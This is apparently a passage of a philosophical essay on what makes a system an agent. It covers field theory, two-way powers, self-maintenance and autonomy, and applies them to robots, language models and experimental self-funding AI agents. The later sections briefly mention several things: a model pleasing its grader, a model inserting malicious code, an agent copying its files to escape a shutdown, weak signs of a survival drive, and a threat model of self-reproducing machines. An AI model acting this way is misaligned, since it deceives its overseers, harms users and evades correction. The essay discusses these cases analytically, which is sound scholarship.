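Babcock and McShea explain goal-directedness with what they call field theory. A field is a larger structure that surrounds a smaller thing and can guide it, such as the light in the sky or a chemical gradient. On this theory, something is goal-directed when a field keeps guiding it toward an end state, even after a disturbance.

A dung beetle needs its nervous system to escape from the dung pile, but the nervous system cannot supply the direction by itself. The beetle gets that from the pattern of polarised light overhead. In experiments by Dacke and colleagues (2013), beetles wearing shields that blocked their view of the sky could not find their way. Babcock and McShea argue on engineering grounds that a beetle relying on a built-in map would go wrong wherever the map did not match the ground, and one relying on a stored sequence of steps would be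 lost as soon as something knocked it off course. A beetle that uses the sky can still get its direction after any such mishap.

Gravity guides the rock in the well in the same way, which is why the rock counts as minimally goal-directed. An agent, however, must contain both the guiding field and the part that the field guides. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers leaving a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, however hard the swimmer fights it. The other swims out to escape the noise of children playing. The noise is external, but the second swimmer's movement depends on a want. Babcock and McShea picture this want as a large pattern of brain activity that directs a smaller motor centre within it, which directs the muscles. The first swimmer still controls some strokes, but not the drift out to sea.

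The rock contains no such structure, so it has almost no agency. *E. coli* has some because it controls its own flagella. Agency increases with the number and depth of these internal levels. A dung beetle has more agency than a bacterium because it has more and deeper systems for steering by light, avoiding obstacles, and following the smells of dung and mates. Humans have far more still. Babcock and McShea treat this relationship as a rule of thumb, since deep nesting makes a high degree of agency possible but does not guarantee it.

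The theory doesn't require an agent to be alive. Warm air rising from the sea drives a hurricane from outside, which gives it no more agency than the rock. But once the storm has an eye, the larger rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. One part of the storm is then guiding another, so Babcock and McShea credit the hurricane with some agency. Whether it has functional control is much less clear, because no feature of the storm obviously specifies a target state.

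### More agency and less food

If agency depends on guidance from inside, guidance from outside should reduce it. Babcock and McShea accept this even for a feeding bacterium. In a food gradient, *E. coli* drifts toward the food. In plain water it still runs and tumbles, but in no particular direction. Babcock and McShea think it has more agency in plain water, because only its internal structures determine where it goes. A bacterium that stays outside the gradient "is fully agential, but it ultimately starves". They compare it to a person who lives beyond the reach of any laws. They expect that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who tie agency to self-maintenance, would not call this aimless swimming agency.

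This conflicts with the can-do notion, and a beetle with covered eyes shows the conflict more clearly than the bacterium does. The beetle has lost competence because it can no longer reliably get away from the pile, but according to field theory it has gained agency, because all the causes of its movement now lie under its skin. The bacterium in plain water feeds less successfully but keeps its competence, since it would still climb a gradient if it met one.

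Babcock and McShea anticipate the objection and regard this consequence as a virtue of their theory. They argue that agency, like many biological properties, is most useful in moderation. Organisms thrive by giving up some of it to the environment, which lets them find their way around and use its resources. This position is coherent, and we have no reason to assume that more agency must always be good for an organism. But it means they are measuring independence from outside guidance, which differs from the ability to bring about results.

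The paper compares agents by the share of guidance that comes from inside and by the number and depth of internal levels, and these two measures can also give different results. In its description of the beetle, light directs the optic lobe, the optic lobe directs the central complex of the brain, the central complex directs slices within it, and the slices' signals direct the motor system. Only the first of these four steps starts outside the beetle. Covering the beetle's eyes removes that step, so the share of guidance from inside rises from three quarters to all of it. But there are still at most three inside steps, and the nesting is no deeper, so the beetle's agency should not increase if it depends on the number and depth of internal levels.

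It is also doubtful that the sky takes control away from the beetle. Two beetles that leave opposite sides of a pile can use the same sky to go in opposite directions. The light provides information, but the beetle's own state determines how the beetle uses it. A rip current, by contrast, supplies the force that moves the swimmer. Field theory treats both the sky and the current as external guidance, but only the current prevents the swimmer from reaching a goal.

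### Thermostats, robots and AI agents

The following applications of field theory to machines are not Babcock and McShea's own. The air in a room surrounds a thermostat and guides it, as the sky guides the beetle. Inside the thermostat, a sensor operates a switch. This hierarchy is very shallow, so the thermostat has hardly more agency than the rock. In the heated house as a whole, the heater warms the air and the air guides the thermostat. The guiding field and the guided part are both inside this larger system, so the house seems to have some agency.

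So whether the control is internal depends on where we draw the boundary. Babcock and McShea accept that insect colonies raise a similar difficulty, because the colony may be the agent for many kinds of behaviour and each ant mainly a part of it. They think agency becomes uncertain wherever the line between inside and outside is unclear. With a house, though, both boundaries are clear, and we have to choose between them.

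A robot's controller may have several layers. The lowest might hold each wheel at a set speed, the next might adjust those speeds to avoid obstacles, and the highest might choose the destination. This resembles the beetle's hierarchy, but the layers could be programs on one chip, none of which physically surrounds another. The robot has little agency if field theory requires a guiding field to be larger than what it guides and to enclose it, but considerably more if one layer only has to direct another.

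The looser reading seems better because the layout of a chip should not decide whether a robot is an agent. But on that reading, an engineer could deepen the hierarchy by adding ten layers that pass on commands unchanged, without helping the robot do anything. Babcock and McShea could reply that depth is only a rule of thumb. In that case, we need another way to measure the robot's control, such as its success rate.

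Some layered machines have no single layer in charge. Imperfect Cognitions' *growing autonomy 2* (2019) reports a talk in which Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish described a drone with a hierarchy of feature detectors and a set of controllers. The controllers' outputs compete to operate the motors and other effectors. Field theory can accommodate this design, because systems that work in parallel also add to agency.

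When an AI agent rewrites a payroll system, the company's instructions guide it from outside. The agent's plan then guides its choice of files, which guides its edits. The agent directs very little if a programmer dictates every edit, but it makes most of the decisions if it is only asked for a new payroll system. Field theory plausibly gives it more agency in the second case. But the theory would give even more to an agent that had no task and produced aimless text, just as it does to the bacterium in plain water.

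Control from outside can coexist with control from inside, as it does with the tenant and the heating system. *Control* (tsvibt, 2022) describes chains of control, in which *X* controls *Z* by controlling how *Y* controls *Z*. If the payroll agent gets better at repairing failed tests, both the agent and the company that directs it gain control over the code.

The location of a controller can still affect how much control a system has. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, discusses the remote control of a drone, which depends on feedback about the effects of each command. Dennett and Frankish imagine moving all the pilot's work on board, until the drone is the only agent controlling it. Suppose the same program can run on a ground computer or on a chip in the drone. In good conditions the flights could be identical, but if somebody jams the radio, only the drone with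 the chip holds its position. Location therefore matters on the can-do notion, because an on-board controller lets the drone succeed in more circumstances.

### Determining an outcome and controlling it

If fields direct the beetle from outside and inside, the beetle itself may seem to have nothing left to do. This is a version of an old worry about determinism, the thesis that the facts at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, the beetle's path was fixed before it hatched.

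Babcock and McShea answer with Dennett's 1984 distinction between determining an outcome and controlling it. When someone rolls a pair of dice in a deterministic world, the force and twist of the throw determine how the dice land, but the thrower does not control which numbers come up. Someone who could roll a double six at will would control the numbers, even if earlier causes had determined the decision to try for it. Both throws are determined, so determinism cannot explain why only one of them is controlled.

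We can test for this difference by asking for another number, and Kelley's content sensitivity separates control from luck in the same way. Babcock and McShea use a looser definition, by which *A* controls *B* if and only if changes in *A* are reliably reflected in changes in *B*. Dennett attributes this definition to the psychologist B. F. Skinner. It implies that the wind controls a weathercock, even though the wind has no target direction for it. Functional control also requires a target. This difference helps explain why hurricanes have agency under field theory.

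Dennett describes free will as an especially powerful ability to control oneself, and holds that it depends on neither determinism nor indeterminism. A random event in an ordinary dice thrower's wrist might affect the throw, but it would give the thrower no more control over the numbers. In the *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett attributes a simple form of self-control to bacteria, oak trees and ants. It requires sensitivity to relevant opportunities in the surroundings, but not consciousness.

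### The power to act or refrain

The philosopher Helen Steward thinks determinism would rule out agency. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, she uses a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus between one-way and two-way powers. Copper sulphate has a one-way power to dissolve in water, because in the right conditions it must dissolve. A person has a two-way power to raise an arm, because they could raise it or not in exactly the same conditions. Steward adds that a movement can have its source inside the body without being up to the agent. If she is right, guidance from inside is not enough for agency.

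Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that to act is to settle, at the time of acting, what happens to some part of one's body. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled this, so agents have nothing left to settle and there are no actions.

The disputed premise is that acting means settling something that was still open. Steward defends it as part of how people ordinarily think. From infancy, we regard some things around us as sources of their own movement, with bodies they control. We also assume that desires and decisions, however strong, don't make an action inevitable, because the agent still has to act. This is why we easily understand weakness of will, as when someone decides to get up and then stays in bed. Steward admits this way of thinking could be mistaken, but she thinks it probably evolved because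 it picks out a real difference in nature, so we should trust it unless we have good reason not to.

We think of many animals in this way too. A bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but can still choose its route, stop to reassess, or crouch in a different place. Steward therefore requires only that an agent could have avoided moving in precisely the way it did, even if it could not have avoided the action under a broader description, such as stalking the mouse. Similarly, a parent may be unable to refrain from running into a burning house to save a child, but could use the front door or the back. Including animals makes Steward's position more plausible than the view that humans are the only exception in an otherwise deterministic world.

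The simplest animals may not qualify as agents. *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2022) discusses the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. Its direction depends on fairly few factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If such factors entirely determine its movements, it has nothing to settle, and Steward would class it with robots and self-driving cars. Fulda thinks single-celled organisms are neither machines nor thinkers, because they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognitive agents have.

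### What two-way powers imply for machines

Steward contrasts animals with vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and computers, and doubts that we have a coherent idea of any agent that is not an animal. When a computer opens a program, changes in its parts explain everything that happens. She thinks a whole animal can affect its parts in a way that does not reduce to some parts affecting others.

To type a paragraph, a person must stay upright, watch the screen, recall the language and move eight fingers in the right order. Earlier events in the person's cells might explain each of these separately. But Steward argues that if we cite only those events, it still looks like a coincidence that everything happened together, so we need to mention a higher-level system that coordinates the parts. The need for coordination is real, but it does not clearly separate animals from machines. A computer's operating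 system also coordinates many processes, and engineers can explain how without supposing that anything is undetermined.

Adding randomness to a machine would not give it a two-way power either. A language model often picks its next word partly at random, so it can write two different programs in response to the same request. Even if the random numbers came from an undetermined source, chance would settle which program the model wrote. Steward needs a third possibility, in which neither earlier conditions nor chance settle the result, and she acknowledges that much more needs to be said about how the world could allow for this.

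Compatibilists, who think agency can exist in a deterministic world, can agree that the cat could have taken another route. They may mean that it would have done so if a branch had blocked its path or the mouse had moved. Success rates also measure control by what happens under different conditions, so a cat in a deterministic world could score as highly as any other. In *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation*, Usher (2018) proposes that an agent is responsible for an effect if and only if she is its earliest source of robust causation, through an action that serves her long-term interests. Usher also distinguishes determinism from compulsion, because earlier events can determine what someone does without forcing her to act against her interests.

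Steward holds that an agent must have been able to do otherwise in the actual circumstances, not just in slightly different ones. Compatibilists sometimes object that she assumes what she needs to prove. She replies that they do the same if they start from the theory that an action is just a movement with the right mental causes. Her reply is fair, and it leaves the two sides with rival conceptions of action.

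However, one of Steward's concessions favours the compatibilists. She says that if physicists established determinism beyond doubt, she would have to withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. Presumably she would still believe that a cat stalking a mouse is acting, in which case our confidence that it is acting does not depend on indeterminism. An experiment also could not settle the matter by returning a cat to exactly the same state to see whether it did something else. Tests of control vary the circumstances, and their results would be the same whether or not the cat had a two-way power.

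### The whole organism or only a part

Even within an organism, control can belong to the whole or only to a part. This distinction is central to the philosopher Tyler Burge's account of primitive agency in *Primitive agency and natural norms* (2009). *Agency in the Natural World* (Pollon, 2019) examines Burge's 2010 version, much of which repeats the 2009 wording. Burge grounds action in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not purely from subsystems.

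When a paramecium eats, it turns its whole body so that its gullet opening faces the food. Burge counts this as an action, though the paramecium need not have beliefs or intentions. When proteins pass through its membrane, only part of the cell is at work. In humans, small jumps of the eyes belong to a subsystem. Shivering and coughing belong to the whole person, but Burge considers them passive because central capacities do not normally coordinate them. Shivering comes from inside the body, so an internal source is not enough for agency on this account either.

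Pollon objects that the word "central" does not pick out the processes Burge needs it to. In larger animals, Burge roughly equates central processes with those the central nervous system controls, but the brain controls shivering and coughing too. The closest equivalent in a single cell is the nucleus, which regulates nearly everything the cell does. Yet in many algae, sensors and channels in the cell membrane control swimming more directly than the nucleus does. Burge says his account is guided by examples and is not a definition. Pollon replies that in that case no biological discovery could count against it.

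Disturbing one part of a system and recording which other parts respond might be a better way to draw Burge's distinction. Suppose hair jams the brush of a robot vacuum cleaner. If the brush's controller merely increases the power, one part of the robot is controlling the brush. If the robot also backs away, changes its route and returns later, much more of the system is working toward a clean floor. Likewise, someone who is cold may only shiver, or may use eyes, legs and memory to find a warm room. But this test would not reproduce all of Burge's judgements. In a fever, the body shivers and narrows blood vessels in the skin, and the patient may curl up under a blanket. All of these help raise the body's temperature, but only getting under the blanket seems to be something the patient does.

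## Must an agent keep itself in existence?

Many philosophers and biologists think that only a system that has to act to go on existing can be an agent, because nothing else has anything to gain or lose by what it does. A feverish patient who gets under a blanket has something at stake, because a human body that gets much too cold dies. A heating controller works as well in a cold house as in a warm one, and it can lie unused in a drawer for years. On this view, that difference matters more than who set a system's goals or where its control comes from.

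### How a cell keeps itself going

A bacterium's membrane is a thin, fatty layer that keeps the molecules inside close enough to react with one another. A network of these reactions, called metabolism, breaks down food and uses the energy and materials to build the cell's parts, including new membrane. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up the reactions, wear out, so the cell has to use energy from metabolism to keep repairing or replacing them. The membrane, metabolism and repair therefore depend on one another.

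If we follow these dependencies from any part of the cell, we come back to where we started. This is organisational closure, an arrangement in which the parts of a system produce and maintain one another. Kant described something similar when he called an organism cause and effect of itself. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called it autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell that is closed in this sense must still take in food and expel waste.

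The parts of a car depend on one another too. The engine may drive a water pump, which keeps the engine from overheating. But the engine doesn't make or mend the pump, and a car can sit unused for a year without falling apart. A cell's parts, by contrast, decay unless the cell keeps replacing them. Philosophers call this condition precariousness.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) uses closure to decide what belongs to a system. A process belongs to the network if it depends on at least one other process there, supports at least one other, and would run down if left on its own. Enzyme repair meets these conditions. The supply of sugar in the surrounding water supports the cell but does not depend on it, so it is part of the environment. With a heated house, we had to choose whether to draw the boundary around the thermostat or the whole building, but a cell's own processes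 determine its boundary.

They also explain norms in this way. A cell can fail to repair its membrane and then fall apart, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Conditions are good or bad for the cell depending on what it needs to continue. Sugar, for example, is food only for a cell whose metabolism can use it. Nobody outside the cell has to set this standard, but somebody had to set the thermostat to 20 degrees.

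Functional control faces a difficulty with organisms, which have no dial that shows their target. Closure helps by giving us a reason to single out some of the states that a cell tends toward, namely those it needs to survive. This provides a standard that no outsider chose, but it does not establish that meeting the standard matters to a bacterium. It is also less clear that closure gives the cell any reason to survive. A candle flame goes out without oxygen, but few people would say that the flame ought to get some. Similarly, the fact that a cell will die without sugar implies only that it needs sugar *if* it is to live.

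### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran and colleagues compared definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology. The definitions had a common core, in which a system does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this core they derived three conditions, which they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do it.
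- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is, at least sometimes, the source of its interaction with the environment.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates that interaction according to norms that its own organisation generates or sustains.

A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody uses them together. Barandiaran and colleagues think much the same of robots, whose parts form a unit because a frame holds them together and a designer finds the whole useful. They argue that not all agents can get their identity this way, because if every agent needed an observer to make it an individual, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument proves that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because the regress would also stop if people defined themselves and then picked out the robots.

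The asymmetry condition was the hardest to state. One might say that the source of an action is whatever supplies the energy for it, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One might instead look for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off it differ only for a split second, and then gravity does the rest in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of the interaction:

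*dS/dt* = *F*(*S*, *E*)

*dE/dt* = *G*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*)

The first two equations describe how the system's state *S* and the environment's state *E* affect each other under certain conditions. The third describes how the system, for a limited time, changes one of those conditions, *p*. A diver's leg muscles change *p* from standing on rock to falling through air. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable, so the equations do not always determine whether the system or the environment is the source.

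A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor does not follow any norm of the person's. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten, but the mother, not the kitten, is the source. The table gives their verdicts on these and other cases. A dagger (†) marks an application to a new case.

| System | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent |
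|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in water passively | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that steers by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat† | No | Arguably | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner† | No | Yes | No | No |

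The thermostat may pass the asymmetry condition, because it changes the conditions in the room when it switches on the heating. But its parts do not produce one another, and its norm comes from whoever set the dial. The vacuum cleaner comes a little closer, especially if it returns to its dock when its battery is low. It still falls short because it does not rebuild itself while it is active, as a bacterium does, but only wears out. Its ability to work again after a month in a cupboard with a flat battery does not rule it out, since some bacteria can survive for years as dormant spores.

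The table's entry for the bacterium covers only a cell whose metabolism affects how it swims. But *E. coli* also climbs gradients of methyl-aspartate, which it cannot use as food, because the receptors that guide it respond to the chemical whatever the cell needs. In the formal definition, a system regulates its interaction adaptively only if the change contributes to maintaining some of its own processes. Read literally, this excludes the climb toward methyl-aspartate, even though the cell behaves the same way when it climbs toward a useful nutrient. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about behaviour that is normally adaptive but runs independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. The answer matters because a system is supposed to be able to fail to meet a norm, and a definition that covers only successful regulation leaves no room for failure.

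They do not restrict agency to living things. On their account, life is sufficient for agency because of how living things are organised, and other materials might be organised in the same way. They suggest that habits can form a self-sustaining network, in which each habit persists because the others keep giving it occasions to recur. A robot with such habits might have norms of its own without a metabolism.

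### What language models are, if not agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They accept that these models are agents on some theories. For example, if having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, language models do that well. But Barandiaran and Almendros consider such theories too liberal, because not every output of a system is an action.

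They conclude that the models fail the individuality condition. People build and maintain them, and after training, a model's activity does not produce or even change the model. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

The models also fail the normativity condition, because engineers choose the measure of error used to train them, and a bad answer does not put a model at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model never detects its own mistakes unless somebody prompts it to check. That is no longer true of AI agents. The agent that rewrites a payroll system runs tests and corrects its errors without a reminder. But their main point does not depend on this, since the agent will continue to exist even if the tests keep failing.

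The evidence for asymmetry is mixed. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Adding memory, planning and tools gives it increasing influence over what it later responds to. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to something that rolls downhill but can partly reshape the slope.

They propose calling language models "interlocutor automata". An automaton carries out complicated sequences of operations without human help but does not define its own identity or norms. A language model can also hold a conversation, and it draws on so much human writing that they describe it as a "library-that-talks". Its output often has the structure of purposeful action because people wrote the training texts for their own purposes. They think that when a writer accepts a model's suggestions mid-sentence, the intention behind the text may form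 partly between writer and model. The writer can regard a sentence as his or her own without having written it.

Their vocabulary clarifies how they disagree with the can-do notion. Machines carry out operations, agents perform actions, and "task" covers whatever can be done in either way. Rewriting a payroll system is a task whether a programmer or a program does it. Success rates measure how well a system performs tasks, so Barandiaran and Almendros could accept every such measurement and still deny that the program acts, and better performance alone would not change their verdict.

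### Two warnings from biology

The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) are more pessimistic about machines. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, they hold that only cells have minimal agency. Even viruses lack it, because they can do nothing by themselves and need a host cell to copy them. An AI system likewise cannot maintain itself, reproduce or make its own hardware. They conclude that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it.

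They also argue that an organism's functions are inseparable from the particular molecules that perform them, whereas a hammer can be made of many things and the same software can run on different computers. They infer that agency, too, is probably inseparable from living matter. This inference is weak, because *E. coli* and industrial controllers both use integral feedback. Every agent known to biologists is made of cells, but that is also limited evidence about what else is possible. In *On Minimal Autonomous Agency* (2018), Moreno distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest that could exist, but still thinks that anyone who wants to build an artificial agent has to study how biology produced natural ones.

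The claim that machine agency reflects its makers is more persuasive for a thermostat than for a trained model. For example, o3's tendency to please its grader resulted from what OpenAI's researchers did, but they were not aiming for it. Soto and Sonnenschein also hold that people are wholly responsible for any harm AI causes. That could be true whether or not machines are agents, since a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does.

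In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) starts from a similar account of life but draws a more alarming conclusion. Hossaini argues that today's AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them, and that greater intelligence would not by itself give them goals of their own. The danger would come from "biodigital agents", machines that gather their own energy and reproduce. These machines could be dangerous without being clever, since evolution produced agency long before thought, and bacteria and zebra mussels do a great deal of damage with little or no intelligence.

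Hossaini therefore proposes engineering standards that would limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment. Hossaini also proposes auditing energy use in computer networks to look for agents that have emerged unnoticed, and using methods from epidemiology to help contain them. An advantage of these proposals is that energy is much easier to measure than motives.

But direct energy gathering is a poor sign of danger. A weather station with a solar panel gathers its own energy and is harmless. The unreleased model that tried to get malicious code into a software project ran on electricity that people supplied. A program that copied itself onto strangers' computers would not gather energy directly either, although an audit might reveal it. Hossaini is right that a machine could spread and do harm without being intelligent, but that does not show that a machine must maintain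 itself to be dangerous. Humans can also lose control of a machine that does not maintain itself.

### Robots that grow and replace their parts

If self-maintenance separates organisms from machines, machines that partly maintain themselves should be hard to classify. In *Robot metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) built robots that grow by taking parts from their surroundings and from other robots. They set two conditions for calling this a metabolism. The robot may get physical help with growing only from robots made of the same components, and it may receive only energy and robot parts from outside.

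The basic part is the Truss Link, a motorised bar that weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnet at each end lets it join other links at almost any angle. A single link can only crawl forward and backward. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then combined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

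The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. When Wyder and colleagues made three of the flat shapes crawl off a 30-centimetre ledge, the fall broke them apart, and each regained its shape at least once. Other attempts failed, and some links rolled away down the slope. In another test, a tetrahedron attached itself to a spare link to replace a walking stick that was losing power, then dropped the old one. A tetrahedron on a raised platform also lifted a flat group of links into a pyramid in three of ten attempts, after the researchers had adjusted the set-up over dozens of earlier trials.

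The robots still depended a good deal on people. In every physical experiment, a person at a keyboard controlled the links, either directly or by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The researchers had also arranged the slopes, the ledge and an obstacle to make the folding possible, and the first tetrahedron formed only after many failures. People made the links and supplied them with batteries. The robots could replace a part but not produce one, so they mostly lacked the cycle of production that defines a cell.

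Wyder and colleagues simulated the links without an operator, giving them random commands in 2,000 runs of up to 20 minutes each. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of the runs, but a tetrahedron never did. They infer that more runs would eventually have produced one, so links could grow even if they acted at random. They may be right, but we would also expect no tetrahedra in 2,000 runs if the true rate were zero. The rate was probably below about 0.15% per run.

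These robots satisfy both of the researchers' conditions, because an operator's commands are not physical support. But by the definition of functional control, it was mainly the operator who controlled the robot's shape, because the operator noticed when a link rolled away and decided what to try next. A coding agent maintains itself less than these robots do but has much more control, so a machine can get better at maintaining itself without gaining control.

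### Software agents with a budget to live on

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give software something like a metabolism. They ran six AI agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents used language models from several developers and had no assigned task. Each use of a model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would count as dead. To survive, the agents would have to save money or earn it.

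Each agent woke at intervals and read files that described who it was and how it should act. It could rewrite these files and so change its behavior the next time it woke. Other programs maintained its memory, suggested actions, and looked for lessons in its recent experience.

None of the agents earned enough to survive. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and from 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. Around day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and put on sale. This was the first money any of the agents had earned without being set a task, and it equalled a third of one day's allowance.

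The agents did respond to their conditions. When posting in large quantities attracted little interest, they posted less and tried to write things that only they could write. One of them, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards the agents kept records of how far they trusted each contact and built a system for vouching for one another's identity. These adjustments made up for setbacks but did not pay for the computing the agents used.

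Besides paying the bills, people created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for, partly because websites require phone numbers and other proof that a user is human. They could also stop any agent. In April they replaced a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation with a description of the agents as artificial life. The agents then started many more activities unprompted. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may explain much of this increase, and that the agents could find out what the project was about. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the agents developed a drive to survive.

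Masumori and colleagues do not claim to have created artificial life. They measured how easily a program could tell the agents apart by what they wrote on their own initiative, and found that the differences grew during the first weeks. These differences make the agents individuals in the everyday sense, but the 2009 condition requires that a system produce and maintain itself, and distinctive writing cannot satisfy that requirement.

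It is harder to say whether the agents were precarious. The researchers made the rule that an empty budget meant death and suspended it when the agents could not pay, whereas nobody can suspend a bacterium's need for energy. Still, computing costs money, and the agents would have stopped if everyone had refused to pay. Like the vacuum cleaner, though, they would have stopped with their files intact and ready to run again. They came closest to closure when they rewrote the files that shaped their next session, but that loop did not include the models or the hardware.

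In what may be the most informative result, Masumori and colleagues describe how the same kind of model that competently solves problems it is given was much worse at finding and solving the problems that affected its own survival. Stronger models have come out since, so the agents' earnings are a poor guide to what newer ones could earn. The contrast still shows that a system can be good at many tasks without being good at keeping itself going.

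### Is self-maintenance a mark of agency or of life?

The main objection to this approach is that self-maintenance may be what makes something alive, not what makes it an agent. Imagine two inspection robots in a flooded tunnel, identical except that one makes its own spare parts and the other gets them from a warehouse. On a day when nothing breaks, they find the same cracks and recover from the same obstacles, so it would be odd to say that only one of them was acting.

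Human cases support the same conclusion. A patient whose heart and lungs have failed may depend on a machine to stay alive but still dictate a letter. The patient's cells continue to maintain themselves, so this is not a complete counterexample to the 2009 conditions. But dictating the letter would be no more the patient's own action if the heart recovered. Whether it is the patient's action seems to depend on the patient's control over the words.

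Self-maintenance can still add to control. If the warehouse closes, only the robot that makes its own parts will be inspecting the tunnel a year later. That robot would succeed more often in tests that included long periods without human help. On the can-do notion, self-maintenance is a valuable competence because it greatly extends the circumstances in which a system can hold to a result, but a system can have considerable control without it.

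Defenders of the autonomy view reply that this takes success for granted. We say that the robot succeeds when it finds a crack, but finding cracks is good for the tunnel's owner and makes no difference to the robot. Soto and Sonnenschein ask whether the supposed agent or its creator is to evaluate an AI's success. They think that if only the creator can, the agency is the creator's. A bacterium does not need anyone to evaluate its search for food, because it starves if the search goes badly.

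As this reply points out, the can-do notion leaves out whether a system benefits from reaching its target, and a thermostat does not. But even in organisms, reaching a target is different from benefiting from it. When *E. coli* climbs toward methyl-aspartate, it reaches what it is following but gains no food. A salmon that swims upriver to spawn and then dies has not failed at what it was doing. Counting only self-preserving behaviour as successful would misdescribe both cases.

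A person on hunger strike is an even clearer case, since they deliberately endanger their own life. Barandiaran and colleagues have an answer, because their account allows for norms above the level of metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that maintains an identity by acting, and say that their own wish to write a good paper belongs to their identity as philosophers. A hunger striker might similarly risk bodily survival to remain a certain kind of person.

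That answer makes the theory more plausible for humans but weakens its case against software. If a self-sustaining identity can be a pattern of habits, we need to know why an AI agent's memories and policies could not form one. A language model on its own keeps no trace of what it has done, but an agent that rewrites its own instructions does, and those changes affect its later rewrites. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that an unused habit fades, whereas the agent's files would not decay if it stopped using them. The difference is real, but engineers could remove it by deleting whatever the agent had not used for a month. If the deletion rule would still count as an outside imposition, the objection becomes that people designed the software, rather than that it lacks a precarious identity, and this returns us to the question of intrinsic and derived goals.

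### Separating self-maintenance from agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to build a general theory by separating ideas that the autonomy tradition tends to combine. They distinguish four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Regenerates the structures that make its own processes possible |
| Goal-directedness | Tends to maintain what it needs to stay viable |
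| Agency | Uses anticipation that comes from within to change how it interacts with its environment |
| Open-endedness | Rebuilds what it can sense and do, and the norms that define its future viability |

Not every system meets these conditions in the same order. Some conditions can be ranked because one organisation includes everything in another and more, while others cannot be compared. A system can be autonomous or goal-directed without being an agent, so it must do more than regenerate itself to be one.

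López-Díaz and Gershenson derive anticipation from the different speeds at which the parts of a living system act, decay and get replaced. An enzyme, for instance, may speed up a reaction in a fraction of a second but last for hours before the cell has to replace it. A diagram of closure, in which each part produces another, leaves these speeds out. They argue that once the speeds are included, closure involves more than persistence, because what the system does now has to suit future conditions. *E. coli* may do something like this when it turns down its genes for respiration in warm surroundings, before oxygen runs short.

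They criticise the 2009 account by Barandiaran and colleagues as too permissive because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all return to a stable state. This is not quite fair, since the account explicitly rejects norms that come from outside, which excludes the thermostat, and a flame does not evidently regulate its exchange with the air according to what it needs. The criticism applies better to the broad idea of goal-directedness, under which even a rock falling down a well qualifies.

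A stronger reason for a new theory is that the old one is hard to apply. Barandiaran and colleagues said that an ideal definition would let us take any physical system or simulation and work out, almost automatically, what the system was, what its norms were and whether it was acting, but admitted that theirs could not yet do this. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a set of measurable signs for each of their conditions, so that an experiment could count against calling something an agent. They describe the set as provisional.

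López-Díaz and Gershenson make anticipation the mark of agency, which brings their theory closer to Davoody Beni's, on which an agent models the outcomes of its possible actions. Some AI agents can do that. For example, one that learned its server was about to shut down could copy its files to another machine, acting on a prediction about its own future. But López-Díaz and Gershenson ground agency in organisms that regenerate themselves, and this agent would not have made either machine. On the biological route they describe, it would have anticipation without the underlying autonomy. They allow exceptions to their conditions, however, so an artificial system might become an agent in another way.

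## Is there a fact about which systems are agents?

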